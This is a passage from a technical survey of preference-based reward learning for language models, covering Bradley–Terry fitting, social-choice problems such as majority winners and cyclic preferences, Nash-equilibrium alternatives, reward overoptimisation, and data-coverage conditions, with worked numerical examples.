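|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
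| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting loses about 6% of the information at K = 4 and 12.5% at K = 9, approaching 25% as K grows. Counting each ranking of nine as 36 labels would be a bigger mistake, because it overstates the amount of data about threefold. Accordingly, n is the number of rankings in the theorems of Zhu and colleagues.

Other effects can easily mask a loss this small. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can improve sample efficiency under the Plackett–Luce model, but found that a method based on splitting was faster and performed better in practice. It also cites a result by Xu and Kankanhalli that favours the direct fit. When some preferences are nearly certain, a small change in one win probability can greatly change the model's predictions for other pairs, and Plackett–Luce is less sensitive to this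 than Bradley–Terry. People can also rank only a limited number of responses reliably, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of at most seven.

### Faster rates when the best response has a clear lead

When one response is much better than the other, comparisons easily show which is better but reveal little about the size of the difference. If the true reward difference is 5, a single comparison favours the better response 99.3% of the time. If it is 0.1, about 1,100 comparisons are needed for the majority to favour the better response with 95% probability. A greedy policy depends only on which response has the highest reward, so the best response is easier to recover when it has a clear lead.

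Luo and colleagues quantify this for reward models that are deep neural networks. Their margin condition limits how often the best response only narrowly beats an alternative. For every t below 1/2, the best response's win probability is within t of 1/2 on at most a share c·t^(α/(1−α)) of prompts, where c is a constant. A larger α means fewer narrow wins. If the fitted reward has mean squared error E, they show that the greedy policy's shortfall in plain reward is at most a constant times E^(1/(3−2α)). The exponent is 1/3 without the condition and rises to 1 as α approaches 1. Ignoring constants, E = 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 without the condition, 0.03 at α = 1/2 and 0.001 as α approaches 1.

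The bound on E shrinks very slowly because Luo and colleagues assume only that the reward is a smooth function of its inputs. With N comparisons, d input dimensions and smoothness β, the bound is of order N^(−β/[(d+2β)(3−2α)]). Even with ten dimensions, β = 1 and α close to 1, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons. Text has far more than ten dimensions, so although the theorem explains why clear preferences help, we cannot use it to predict how many labels a language model needs.

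Chen and Tan obtain a much faster rate for linear rewards with an algorithm called RL-LOW. It converts the win rate of each compared pair into a reward difference with the log-odds formula. To estimate the difference between any two responses, it then takes a weighted sum of these measured differences, choosing the weights that reproduce the two responses' feature difference with the least noise. Finally, it selects the response that is at least level with every other. For large enough n, the expected shortfall in plain reward is at most

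exp(−n/(C·H)), where H is the largest value of V/Δ² over all prompts and all inferior responses.

Here V measures the noise in the estimated difference between the inferior response and the best one, Δ is the true difference, and C depends on the reward limit. Chen and Tan also prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on H in general.

The simplest case shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose annotators compare two responses n times, and the better one leads by 1 in reward, so that it wins 73% of comparisons on average under the Bradley–Terry model. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the chance that it fails to win a majority by exp(−0.107n), which is 0.5% after 50 comparisons and 0.002% after 100. With a lead of 0.1, it takes about 4,200 comparisons to bring the bound down to 0.5%. Guarantees of order 1/√n are weaker because they have to hold for every lead, including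 those that n comparisons can barely detect.

For language models, the exponential rate may begin only at very large n, because the hardest prompt determines H. Chen and Tan also assume that each prompt has a single best response, but a good answer can usually be worded in many equally good ways. Like Luo and colleagues, they analyse a policy that always gives the response it ranks highest. The tilted policy at moderate η also depends on the sizes of the reward differences, and a clear lead for the best response does not make those easier to estimate.

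### Comparisons or numerical ratings

Developers sometimes have a numerical score for each response, from human raters or from a program that checks answers, and can fit either the scores or the differences between them. Shah and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at the same rate for scores and comparisons, apart from constant factors, as the numbers of items and measurements grow, even though a comparison yields at most one bit and a score can carry more. The better choice then depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is.

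Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, examine when developers who already have scores should fit the differences between them instead. They assume each score is the sum of a part the model can learn and an offset that depends only on the prompt, as when raters mark every answer to a hard question low. A pointwise fit, which predicts each score separately, has to account for the offset and can distort the rest of the reward if the model's function class cannot represent the offset. A pairwise fit predicts the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the offset cancels. Omitting the offset from the reward doesn't change the tilted policy.

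Lee and colleagues construct a problem in which the greedy policy from the pointwise fit falls substantially short of the best policy however many prompts are used, while the pairwise fit almost always finds the best responses. But for linear rewards, neither method is always better. If responses to the same prompt seldom differ in the features that matter, a pairwise fit has few informative differences to learn from, whereas a pointwise fit can also use differences between prompts. In their simulations, the pointwise fit did better when there was no offset, and the pairwise fit overtook it as the offset grew.

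Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on language-model responses. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with three existing reward models. They then trained linear models on 800 of the prompts and measured how well the top-scoring responses did on the other 200. With at least 64 scored responses per training prompt, the pairwise fit had a smaller shortfall for all three sources of scores. With 512, the shortfall was between 9.7% and 24% smaller. These fits used squared error on numerical scores, and they leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss that developers use with human comparisons.

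## When no single reward explains the comparisons

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rates of a against b and of b against c determine the win rate of a against c. Annotators with different tastes can easily produce win rates that break this rule, and then no reward function matches all the win rates, however flexible the reward model is. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the general test that a matching reward exists exactly when the log-odds of the win rates, log[P/(1 − P)] for a win rate P, add up to zero around every closed loop of compared responses.

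### What the fit converges to

Developers can fit the model even when the data fail this test. Suppose a beats b with true probability P, and the fitted reward implies a probability Q. The average logistic loss on this pair is −P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q), which equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the two win probabilities. With unlimited data, the fit therefore minimises

Σ μ(a, b) KL(P(a beats b) ‖ σ(r(a) − r(b))),

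where μ(a, b) is the share of comparisons that involve a and b. This is the sense in which the fit is the closest Bradley–Terry model.

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, every term can be zero, so μ has no effect on the limit as long as the comparisons determine the reward. If the model is wrong, improving the fit on one pair worsens it on another, and μ determines how much each pair counts. Collecting more comparisons from the same μ only gives a more precise estimate of the same compromise. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the best fit gets any pair's win rate wrong, sampling the same responses in different proportions leads to a different reward.

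### A majority winner that comes second

Suppose a user asks for comments on a poem. Response A is frank criticism, B mixes praise with criticism, and C is pure praise. Among annotators, 55% rank the responses A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority therefore prefers A to either alternative, since A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 55% with C, while B wins every comparison with C.

Let A–B comparisons be w times as frequent as A–C comparisons and as B–C comparisons. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each reward is zero, so each response's fitted wins must equal its actual wins, weighted by frequency. For A and B this gives

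w[σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.55] + [σ(r_A − r_C) − 0.55] = 0,

w[σ(r_B − r_A) − 0.45] + [σ(r_B − r_C) − 1] = 0.

Subtract the second equation from the first and use σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t):

w[2σ(r_A − r_B) − 1] + [σ(r_A − r_C) − σ(r_B − r_C)] = 0.10w − 0.45.

Both brackets on the left have the same sign as r_A − r_B, so A comes first exactly when 0.10w > 0.45, or w > 4.5. A leads B by 10 percentage points in direct comparisons, but B's record against C is 45 points better than A's. To make up for that, direct comparisons of A and B have to be more than 4.5 times as frequent as those of each other pair, or more than about 69% of all comparisons.

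When all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted rewards are 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. The fit predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, but the true figure is 45%. Collecting more data from the same mix of pairs would not correct this error.

The required frequency ratio also depends on the size of the majority. If a share m of annotators rank A, B, C and the rest rank B, C, A, the ratio is (1 − m)/(2m − 1), which is 2 for a 60% majority and 1 for a two-thirds majority. With equal frequencies, A therefore comes first only if more than two-thirds of annotators favour it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same structure, in which three out of five people rank blue first but the standard fit favours red.

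Even annotators who share one set of values can produce comparisons that no single reward explains. Xing considers the case where they notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose that A is best, B second and C worst, and that annotators prefer A to B and A to C only 55% of the time because the difference is hard to see, but prefer B to C 73% of the time. The majority is right on every pair, but if all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted reward ranks B above A.

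### How strong optimisation magnifies the error

A reward difference of 0.53 looks modest, but the KL-regularised policy multiplies it by η in the exponent. If the base policy gives each of the three responses to the poem request the same probability, the plug-in policy gives B the following probabilities:

| Frequency of A–B pairs relative to each other pair | r_B − r_A | B at η = 1 | B at η = 10 | B at η = 50 |
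|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 55% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 46% | 71% | 98.9% |
| 4.5 | 0 | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | −0.10 | 42% | 28% | 0.8% |

The mix of comparisons hardly matters at η = 1, but at η = 50, raising the relative frequency of A–B pairs from 3 to 9 switches the model from nearly always giving B to nearly always giving A, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model.

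### Borda scores and majority winners

The fit follows an old voting rule. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against a randomly drawn rival. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that Bradley–Terry fitting combines the preferences of different annotators by this rule, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose that both responses in each comparison are independent draws from the same distribution, and that each response can have its own reward. The first-order condition then says that

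Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so responses with higher Borda scores have higher fitted rewards. With the other two responses weighted equally, the Borda scores are 0.725 for B, 0.55 for A and 0.225 for C.

Under this way of sampling, A comes first in the poem example exactly when C makes up less than 10% of the sampled responses, whatever the proportions of A and B. A base policy that often produces flattery would therefore put B above A just by producing many versions of C, which no annotator prefers to B. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. Developers then have to decide how to measure similarity between responses.

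B isn't obviously the wrong answer. Everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 45% of annotators rank A last. If each annotator values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their third at 0, the average value is 1.45 for B and 1.10 for A. But if the 55% who prefer A value it at 10 and everything else stays the same, A's average rises to 5.5, even though the rankings are identical. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda scores favour broadly acceptable responses, and that critics see this as a bias towards bland ones.

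### Cyclic preferences

Sometimes there is no majority winner to recover. Suppose that, from best to worst, a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

If all pairs are equally frequent, the three fitted rewards are equal, so the plug-in policy equals the base policy at every η. If A–B comparisons are more frequent than the other two, A gets the highest reward because it usually wins them. If annotators never compare C with A, A's fitted reward is 1.39 higher than C's, although two-thirds of people prefer C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a cycle of this kind to show how sensitive the standard method is to which comparisons the dataset contains.

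*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that even with three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if no response beats every other by majority, there must be a cycle. The converse is false, because a cycle among mediocre responses does not prevent another response from beating all of them.

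### What social choice theory allows

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, offers standards for judging a fitted reward. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the collective ranking agrees. Pairwise majority consistency requires the collective ranking to match the majority on every pair whenever a single ranking can do so. The Borda rule satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency. In the poem example, the ranking A, B, C matches every majority, but the fit with equal frequencies returns B, A, C.

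Restricting the reward to a limited class can break even Pareto optimality. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are linear in fixed features. It proves that minimising the logistic loss, or any of a wide range of other convex losses, violates both standards for some populations, even when every pair is equally frequent. The paper assumes that a linear reward can represent each annotator's own ranking, so some linear reward agrees with every unanimous preference, but minimising the loss can fail to find one. This can happen because all comparisons share the same weights, and the weights that best fit many other comparisons can get a unanimous preference about a minor feature wrong.

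A richer reward class does not necessarily help. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy found the same failures for polynomial rewards of bounded degree. Ge and colleagues give a voting-based rule that satisfies both standards under their assumptions. Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about individual rankings and add a separate correction to each response's linear reward, keeping the total correction as small as possible. The corrected reward satisfies the standards, but developers cannot compute corrections for responses that annotators have never ranked. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also developed a version that penalises errors in the linear part itself. On a dataset of human deliberation, that linear reward violated the standards 16% less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

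Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect replacement for the Bradley–Terry fit. If a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair without regard to the other options, it must copy one person's ranking. The Bradley–Terry fit violates the last of these conditions, because how often C appears in the comparisons can reverse the order of A and B. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF, along with Sen's theorem, which implies that a rule that accepts all possible preferences and respects unanimity can protect the individual rights of at most one person.

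### A Nash equilibrium under a general preference model

Munos and colleagues propose dropping the reward. Their method trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. It then looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where P(π beats π′) is the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, and by symmetry it wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the poem example the equilibrium always gives A. It gives each response a third of the time in the symmetric cycle.

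If the preference model is accurate, how often each pair appears in the data no longer affects the target. The model can predict that A beats B 55% of the time regardless of how often B beats C.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, add a KL penalty for each player:

J(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − (1/η) KL(π‖π₀) + (1/η) KL(π′‖π₀).

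At the equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to π₀(y) exp(η P(y beats π)), so its win rate against the policy takes the place of the reward. With equal base probabilities in the poem example, the equilibrium at η = 10 gives A 55%, B 41% and C 4%. At η = 50, A gets 90% and B 9%. A dominates only under strong optimisation because its win rate is just a few percentage points higher than B's. These values of η are not directly comparable with those for a reward, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. Near an even split, a one-percentage-point change in win rate corresponds to a reward change of about 0.04.

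The method has several drawbacks. Comparing N candidate responses takes N(N − 1)/2 evaluations of the preference model, whereas a reward model needs N. Training also has to find an equilibrium against an opponent that changes as the policy does. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, uses a mixture of the base and current policies as the opponent. They prove that it converges to the regularised equilibrium when each response has its own adjustable probability, which is not the case for a neural network. Ye and colleagues' guarantee for a fixed dataset requires the data to represent the target policy paired with every possible opponent, which they consider unlikely for long responses.

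An equilibrium also may not reflect the range of people's views. When a majority winner exists, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives that response, however large the minority that prefers another. In the poem example, it always gives A, and it would switch to always giving B if A's support fell from 51% to 49%. In a nearly symmetric cycle, however, Munos and colleagues show that the equilibrium changes gradually with the population, while a tiny change in the population makes the unpenalised reward-based policy switch completely from one response to another.

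Maximising expected reward and maximising win rate can favour different policies even when the Bradley–Terry model is exact. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the set of allowed policies is restricted, and the policy with the highest expected reward loses to another slightly more than half the time. A response with a much higher reward than its rivals can greatly raise a policy's expected reward, but each comparison it wins counts as only one win.

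### Learning a target distribution

A different approach is to specify the distribution of responses that the model should learn. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual objective never does this. If developers keep the KL penalty fixed as data accumulate, it continues to pull the policy towards the base policy. If they remove it, the policy becomes deterministic. The paper instead assumes that there is an ideal language model π* and that

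P(a beats b) = π*(a)^γ / (π*(a)^γ + π*(b)^γ).

It then proposes three training objectives and proves that, for each, the KL divergence between the ideal and trained models shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The first maximises the likelihood of the comparisons directly. The second trains the policy to reproduce the preferences predicted by a reward model. The third, which closely resembles the usual objective, maximises expected fitted reward plus γ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability.

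The guarantees assume that the ideal model belongs to the class being trained and that the data cover the responses that model would give. The method still assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, with reward γ log π*, so the poem example causes the same problem as before. With equal frequencies and γ = 1, the method's target is 55% B, 33% A and 12% C. With γ = 0.1, it is 99.5% B. Comparisons alone cannot determine γ, so developers have to choose it, as they do η.

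The entropy version also has no base policy in its target, so the reward model has to score nonsensical strings low enough that their total probability stays small despite their vast number. In practice, the paper adds a KL penalty towards the base policy.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for a policy that reflects the share of the population behind each response. For the poem request, this could mean giving A 55% of the time and B 45%. The share of people who rank a response first cannot exceed its lowest win rate, which is 55% for A, 45% for B and zero for C. These limits add up to 100%, as the shares must, so each share equals its limit. In most cases, win rates only set upper limits on the shares. The paper also shows that its method satisfies pairwise majority consistency only in the limit where it stops being proportional, so developers have to choose between representing minorities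 in the output and following the majority on every pair.

### The case for Bradley–Terry as an approximation

Xiao and colleagues argue that the usual data-collection process avoids much of the problem. Most datasets contain at most one label per pair, so each recorded win rate is 0 or 1. They prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks a response first if that response beats every other in the recorded labels. But those labels can differ from the majority preferences of the population. If annotators label each pair in the poem example once and independently, A wins both of its comparisons in only 30% of datasets, B wins both of its comparisons in 45%, and the remaining 25% contain a cycle. A reward model that generalises across many similar prompts will also tend to average such labels, and so rank responses by their Borda scores again.

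When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing their labels with the majority vote before fitting. The fit then ranks responses by how many other responses they beat (the Copeland rule), and A comes first. This takes many more labels, because when true support is 55%, a pair needs about 270 labels for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Majority voting also treats a 55% preference the same as a unanimous one.

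Evidence from real votes suggests that the misfit can be small. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. The difference was statistically significant, but the best Bradley–Terry fit lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a correction for noise. These votes compare whole models across many prompts, and this averaging can create cycles or hide strong disagreement about particular responses.

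Accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because even the correct reward predicts only 73% of labels when the true reward difference is one unit. The test accuracies of around 70% that Ye and colleagues cite for Bradley–Terry reward models therefore may not show, as they suggest, that the model struggles with human preferences. Their direct comparison is more informative, because it trained a general preference model and a Bradley–Terry model from the same LLaMA3-8B model on the same data. The general preference model chose the better answer in 94.8% of reasoning tests, against 87.8% for the Bradley–Terry model. On ordinary chat, the Bradley–Terry model was slightly ahead, with 99.4% against 98.9%. Each test has one designated better answer, so the results do not show which model handles disagreement better.

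The case for Bradley–Terry also depends on what developers want to achieve. Halpern and colleagues describe worst-case results for average reward across a population in which each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards between 0 and 1. The parameter s measures how reliably annotators choose the response they value more. Without a KL penalty, the best possible average reward can be at least about s times that of the standard method when s is large, but it is at most about s/2 times that of the Nash equilibrium. No method that sees only one comparison per annotator can guarantee a smaller ratio than the Nash equilibrium does.

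*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* reaches a more favourable conclusion about the standard method by considering where the compared responses come from. If they come from the same distribution as the base policy's outputs, the trained model's average usefulness can come close to the highest any model could achieve. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This supports the standard method when the goal is average usefulness, but it does not mean the model will give the majority's preferred response.

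## Coverage: from reward error to policy error

Suppose again that the Bradley–Terry model is exact and that the true reward belongs to the class being fitted. The choice of which responses to compare still matters, because a finite dataset leaves larger errors in the fitted reward for responses that annotators seldom saw, and optimisation can move the policy towards those responses.

### How optimisation amplifies reward errors

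Let u(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the error in the fitted reward. Under the plug-in policy π̂, the odds between two responses are

π̂(a)/π̂(b) = [π⋆(a)/π⋆(b)] × exp(η[u(a) − u(b)]).

A reward error that both responses share cancels, but η multiplies any error in the difference between their rewards. In the earlier threshold example, the best response had a base probability of 0.001 and a lead of one unit, and the tilted policy produced it 90% of the time at η = 9.1. An error of 0.3 in that lead changes the odds by a factor of exp(9.1 × 0.3), or about 15. The plug-in policy produces the best response only 37% of the time if the fitted lead is 0.7, and 99.3% of the time if it is 1.3.

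Overestimating a rare, poor response can do more damage. Suppose the base policy gives an excellent response a (reward 1) and a poor response c (reward 0) with probability 0.001 each, and an equally poor response b the rest of the time. The fitted reward model is right about a and b but gives c a reward of 1.3. An error of this size is quite likely if annotators compare 1,000 pairs drawn from the base policy, because c appears in about two of them, and two comparisons leave a standard error of about 1.4.

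| η | Probability of c | Fitted reward of the policy | True reward of the policy | True reward with an exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 37% | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 81% | 1.15 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 9.1 | 93% | 1.27 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 99% | 1.30 | 0.01 | over 0.99 |

The true reward rises a little and then falls, while the fitted reward keeps rising. This is overoptimisation, which *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) also attributes to drift away from the responses the data cover. Underestimating c's reward by 1.3 would have done no harm, because a good policy avoids c anyway.

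### The base policy and the comparison distribution

The base policy π₀ sets the probabilities that optimisation reweights, and the comparison distribution μ determines how accurately the fit estimates each reward. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) notes that some papers assume π₀ and μ are the same and others do not. They are the same if developers draw both responses in every comparison from the base policy.

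Suppose instead that developers fit a reward to PRISM, whose answers come from many models, and use it to train their own model. If their model adds a stock phrase to 5% of its answers and no model in PRISM uses that phrase, those answers have substantial probability under the base policy but appear in no comparisons, so the reward model can only extrapolate to them. PRISM may also contain many excellent answers that the developers' model would almost never give. The fitted reward can be accurate for these, but the policy will produce them only if η is large.

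For any policy π, the ratio that matters for reward error splits into two factors:

π(y)/μ(y) = [π(y)/π₀(y)] × [π₀(y)/μ(y)].

Optimisation determines π(y)/π₀(y), which is at most e^(ηB) for a tilted policy when rewards span a range B. Data collection determines π₀(y)/μ(y), which is infinite if the base policy can give a response that annotators never see. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) allows π₀ and μ to differ, but requires the data to cover everything the base policy can do in the situations the optimal policy reaches. The tilted policy gives some probability to every response that the base policy might give, including any that are missing from the data.

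### From error on the data to error under a policy

Suppose that both responses in each comparison are independent draws from μ, and let S be the average squared error in the fitted reward difference:

S = E[(u(a) − u(b))²], with a and b drawn from μ.

Only differences matter, so we can shift the fitted reward for each prompt until u averages zero under μ. Expanding the square then gives S = 2E_μ[u²]. For any other policy π,

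E_π[u²] = Σ μ(y) [π(y)/μ(y)] u(y)² ≤ C_π E_μ[u²] = C_π S/2,

where C_π is the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all prompts and responses. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, state this step for any function and any two distributions. If π can give a response that never appears under μ, C_π is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

An average error is never larger than the root-mean-square error, so the fitted reward's error in the average reward of π is at most √(C_π S/2). In the three-response example, with pairs drawn from the base policy, S is only 0.0034, so the typical error in a reward difference is 0.06. But at η = 9.1 the plug-in policy produces response c 932 times as often as the base policy. The bound on the mean squared error under the plug-in policy is therefore 1.57, and the actual error is almost exactly that large.

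To compare the plug-in policy with the target π⋆, write Ĵ for the objective with the fitted reward in place of the true one. Then

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. In each of the other two brackets the KL penalties cancel and leave only an average reward error, so

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C_π⋆ S/2) + √(C_π̂ S/2).

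The same argument works for plain reward, with π̂ as the greedy policy and π⋆ as the best one.

Developers can try to make C_π⋆ small by collecting good responses. They have much less control over C_π̂, because the learned policy depends on random errors in the data and favours responses whose reward the reward model overestimates. Jiang and Xie note that theorists usually deal with this by requiring the data to cover every policy that training might return.

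### All-policy and single-policy coverage

Single-policy coverage requires C_π to be moderate only for the target policy, while all-policy coverage requires the largest C_π among the candidate policies to be moderate.

In the three-response example, suppose annotators mostly compare a with b, so μ gives a and b probability 0.4995 each and c probability 0.001. The tilted policy at η = 9.1 produces response a 90% of the time, so its coverage ratio is 0.9/0.4995, or about 1.8. A policy that always produces c has a ratio of 1,000. If the compared responses came from the base policy instead, even the tilted policy would have a ratio of 900, because a would be as rare in the data as c.

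All-policy coverage is unrealistic for free-form text if the policies to be covered include, for each possible response, one that always gives it. Whatever μ is, some response then has a ratio at least as large as the number of possible responses, which is about 10⁴⁷⁰ for 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Jiang and Xie make the same argument for a tree of decisions, in which each path is a separate policy. The condition becomes realistic only if developers restrict the candidate responses, or if the reward has structure that lets the fit generalise from one response to another.

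Song and colleagues use an intermediate condition that covers only policies within a given KL divergence of the base policy. They warn that the ratio can still grow exponentially with the divergence. For example, raising a response's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10% makes it a billion times as likely but requires a divergence of only about 2.

The largest ratio can also be too strict a measure, since it may belong to a response that the policy rarely gives. Huang, Zhan and colleagues instead use the average ratio under π, which is the sum of π(y)²/μ(y) over all responses. If π gives a response 1% of the time and μ gives it one time in a million, the largest ratio is at least 10,000, but that response adds only 100 to the average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average ratio can replace C_π in the bound on the misjudged reward.

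Wu and colleagues define coverage for pairs of responses. Their ratio divides a pair's probability under two policies, one for each response, by its probability in the data, so it is the product of two single-response ratios. If each response is 30 times as likely under its policy as in the data, the pair's ratio is 900.

### Coverage in feature space

A density ratio treats every response separately, so it ignores what a linear reward can learn about one response from others. Let v = θ̂ − θ⋆ be the error in the fitted weights. Let w be the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector ν, which might describe a common response. The error in the policy's estimated advantage over the reference is v·w, and

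|v·w| ≤ ‖v‖_Σ × Λ, where Λ = √(w·Σ⁻¹w).

Here Σ is the average of ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ over the comparisons, the same matrix used in the weighted error norm for linear rewards. The coverage coefficient Λ is large when w points in a direction along which the compared responses rarely differed. Single-policy coverage requires a moderate Λ for the target policy, and all-policy coverage requires it for every candidate policy.

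In the example of the four answers about the South African president, the reward is 2 for the right name plus 1 for advice to check a source. Suppose that annotators never see the best answer, which has both. Half their comparisons are between the right name and the wrong name, both without advice, and the other half are between the wrong name with advice and the wrong name without it. The density ratio is infinite for a policy that always gives the best answer. In feature space, however, Σ is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries of 1/2. With the worst answer as the reference, w is (1, 1) and Λ is only 2. The error in the best answer's lead over the worst answer is therefore at most twice the typical error on the data, as long as the reward is linear in these two features.

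The reference vector matters because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them determines only the second weight. Without a reference vector, the coverage coefficient for the first response is infinite, because its reward also depends on the undetermined first weight. With the other response as the reference, that weight cancels and the coefficient is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

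*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also measures coverage relative to a reference distribution, but for more general reward classes. Its coverage coefficient is zero when the reference is the target policy's own distribution, because there is then no reward difference to estimate. The paper recommends using the distribution of the collected responses as the reference, so that the guarantee at least compares the learned policy with that distribution.

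In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) measure coverage for general classes of reward functions by how far two candidate rewards can disagree about a response when they nearly agree on the data. For each response, they divide the squared disagreement there by the average squared disagreement on the data, and take the largest ratio over all pairs of candidates. All-policy coverage is the largest value of this quantity over all responses, and single-policy coverage is its average over the target policy's responses. For a linear reward, the calculation again uses Σ⁻¹. In general, neither this single-policy measure nor the density ratio bounds the other up to a constant factor.

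### A four-response failure

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which the data cover the best policy well but the greedy policy still fails. The problem has one prompt and four responses. The true weights are θ⋆ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and the fit is restricted to weights that sum to zero and have length at most 2.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after a misleading label |
|---|---|---|---|
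| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Annotators compare response 1 with response 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, and compare response 2 with response 3 once. Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so their comparisons determine the second weight more precisely as n grows. Only the comparison between responses 2 and 3 gives information about the first weight, which is −1 and makes responses 1 and 2 bad.

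Response 2 wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When it does, the fit makes the first weight positive and, for large n, almost as high as the length limit allows, which gives the fitted rewards in the last column. The greedy policy then picks response 1, which falls 1.0 short of response 4. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 cannot correct this mistake, so the expected shortfall approaches about 0.27 as n grows.

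The theorem states a lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1. The written proof assumes that n is above 500, but the bound also holds for smaller n. Whenever the first fitted weight is positive, response 1 or 2 ranks first, whatever the second weight is. After a win for response 2, the first weight can be zero or negative only if response 1 has won more than 80% of its comparisons. This is never likely enough to bring the expected shortfall below 0.1.

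The fit looks good on the data throughout. With n = 10,000, the first weight is wrong by about 2.4, but it affects only one comparison in 10,000, so the typical error over all comparisons is about 0.03.

The coverage coefficients explain the failure. With response 3 as the reference, response 4 differs only in the second feature, just as responses 1 and 2 differ from each other. Its Λ is therefore close to 1, although no annotator sees it. Comparing response 1 with response 3 also involves the first weight, and the Λ of response 1 is about √n. Multiplying a typical error of order 1/√n on the data by √n leaves an uncertainty about response 1 that does not shrink as n grows.

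### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues analyse is to judge each policy by the lowest reward that the data make plausible. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence set of all allowed weights θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ ≤ f. The norm and the radius f come from the earlier error bound, including its regularising term where needed, so the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.
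3. Choose the policy with the highest value of w·θ̂ − fΛ, which is its estimated advantage over the reference minus a deduction for uncertainty.

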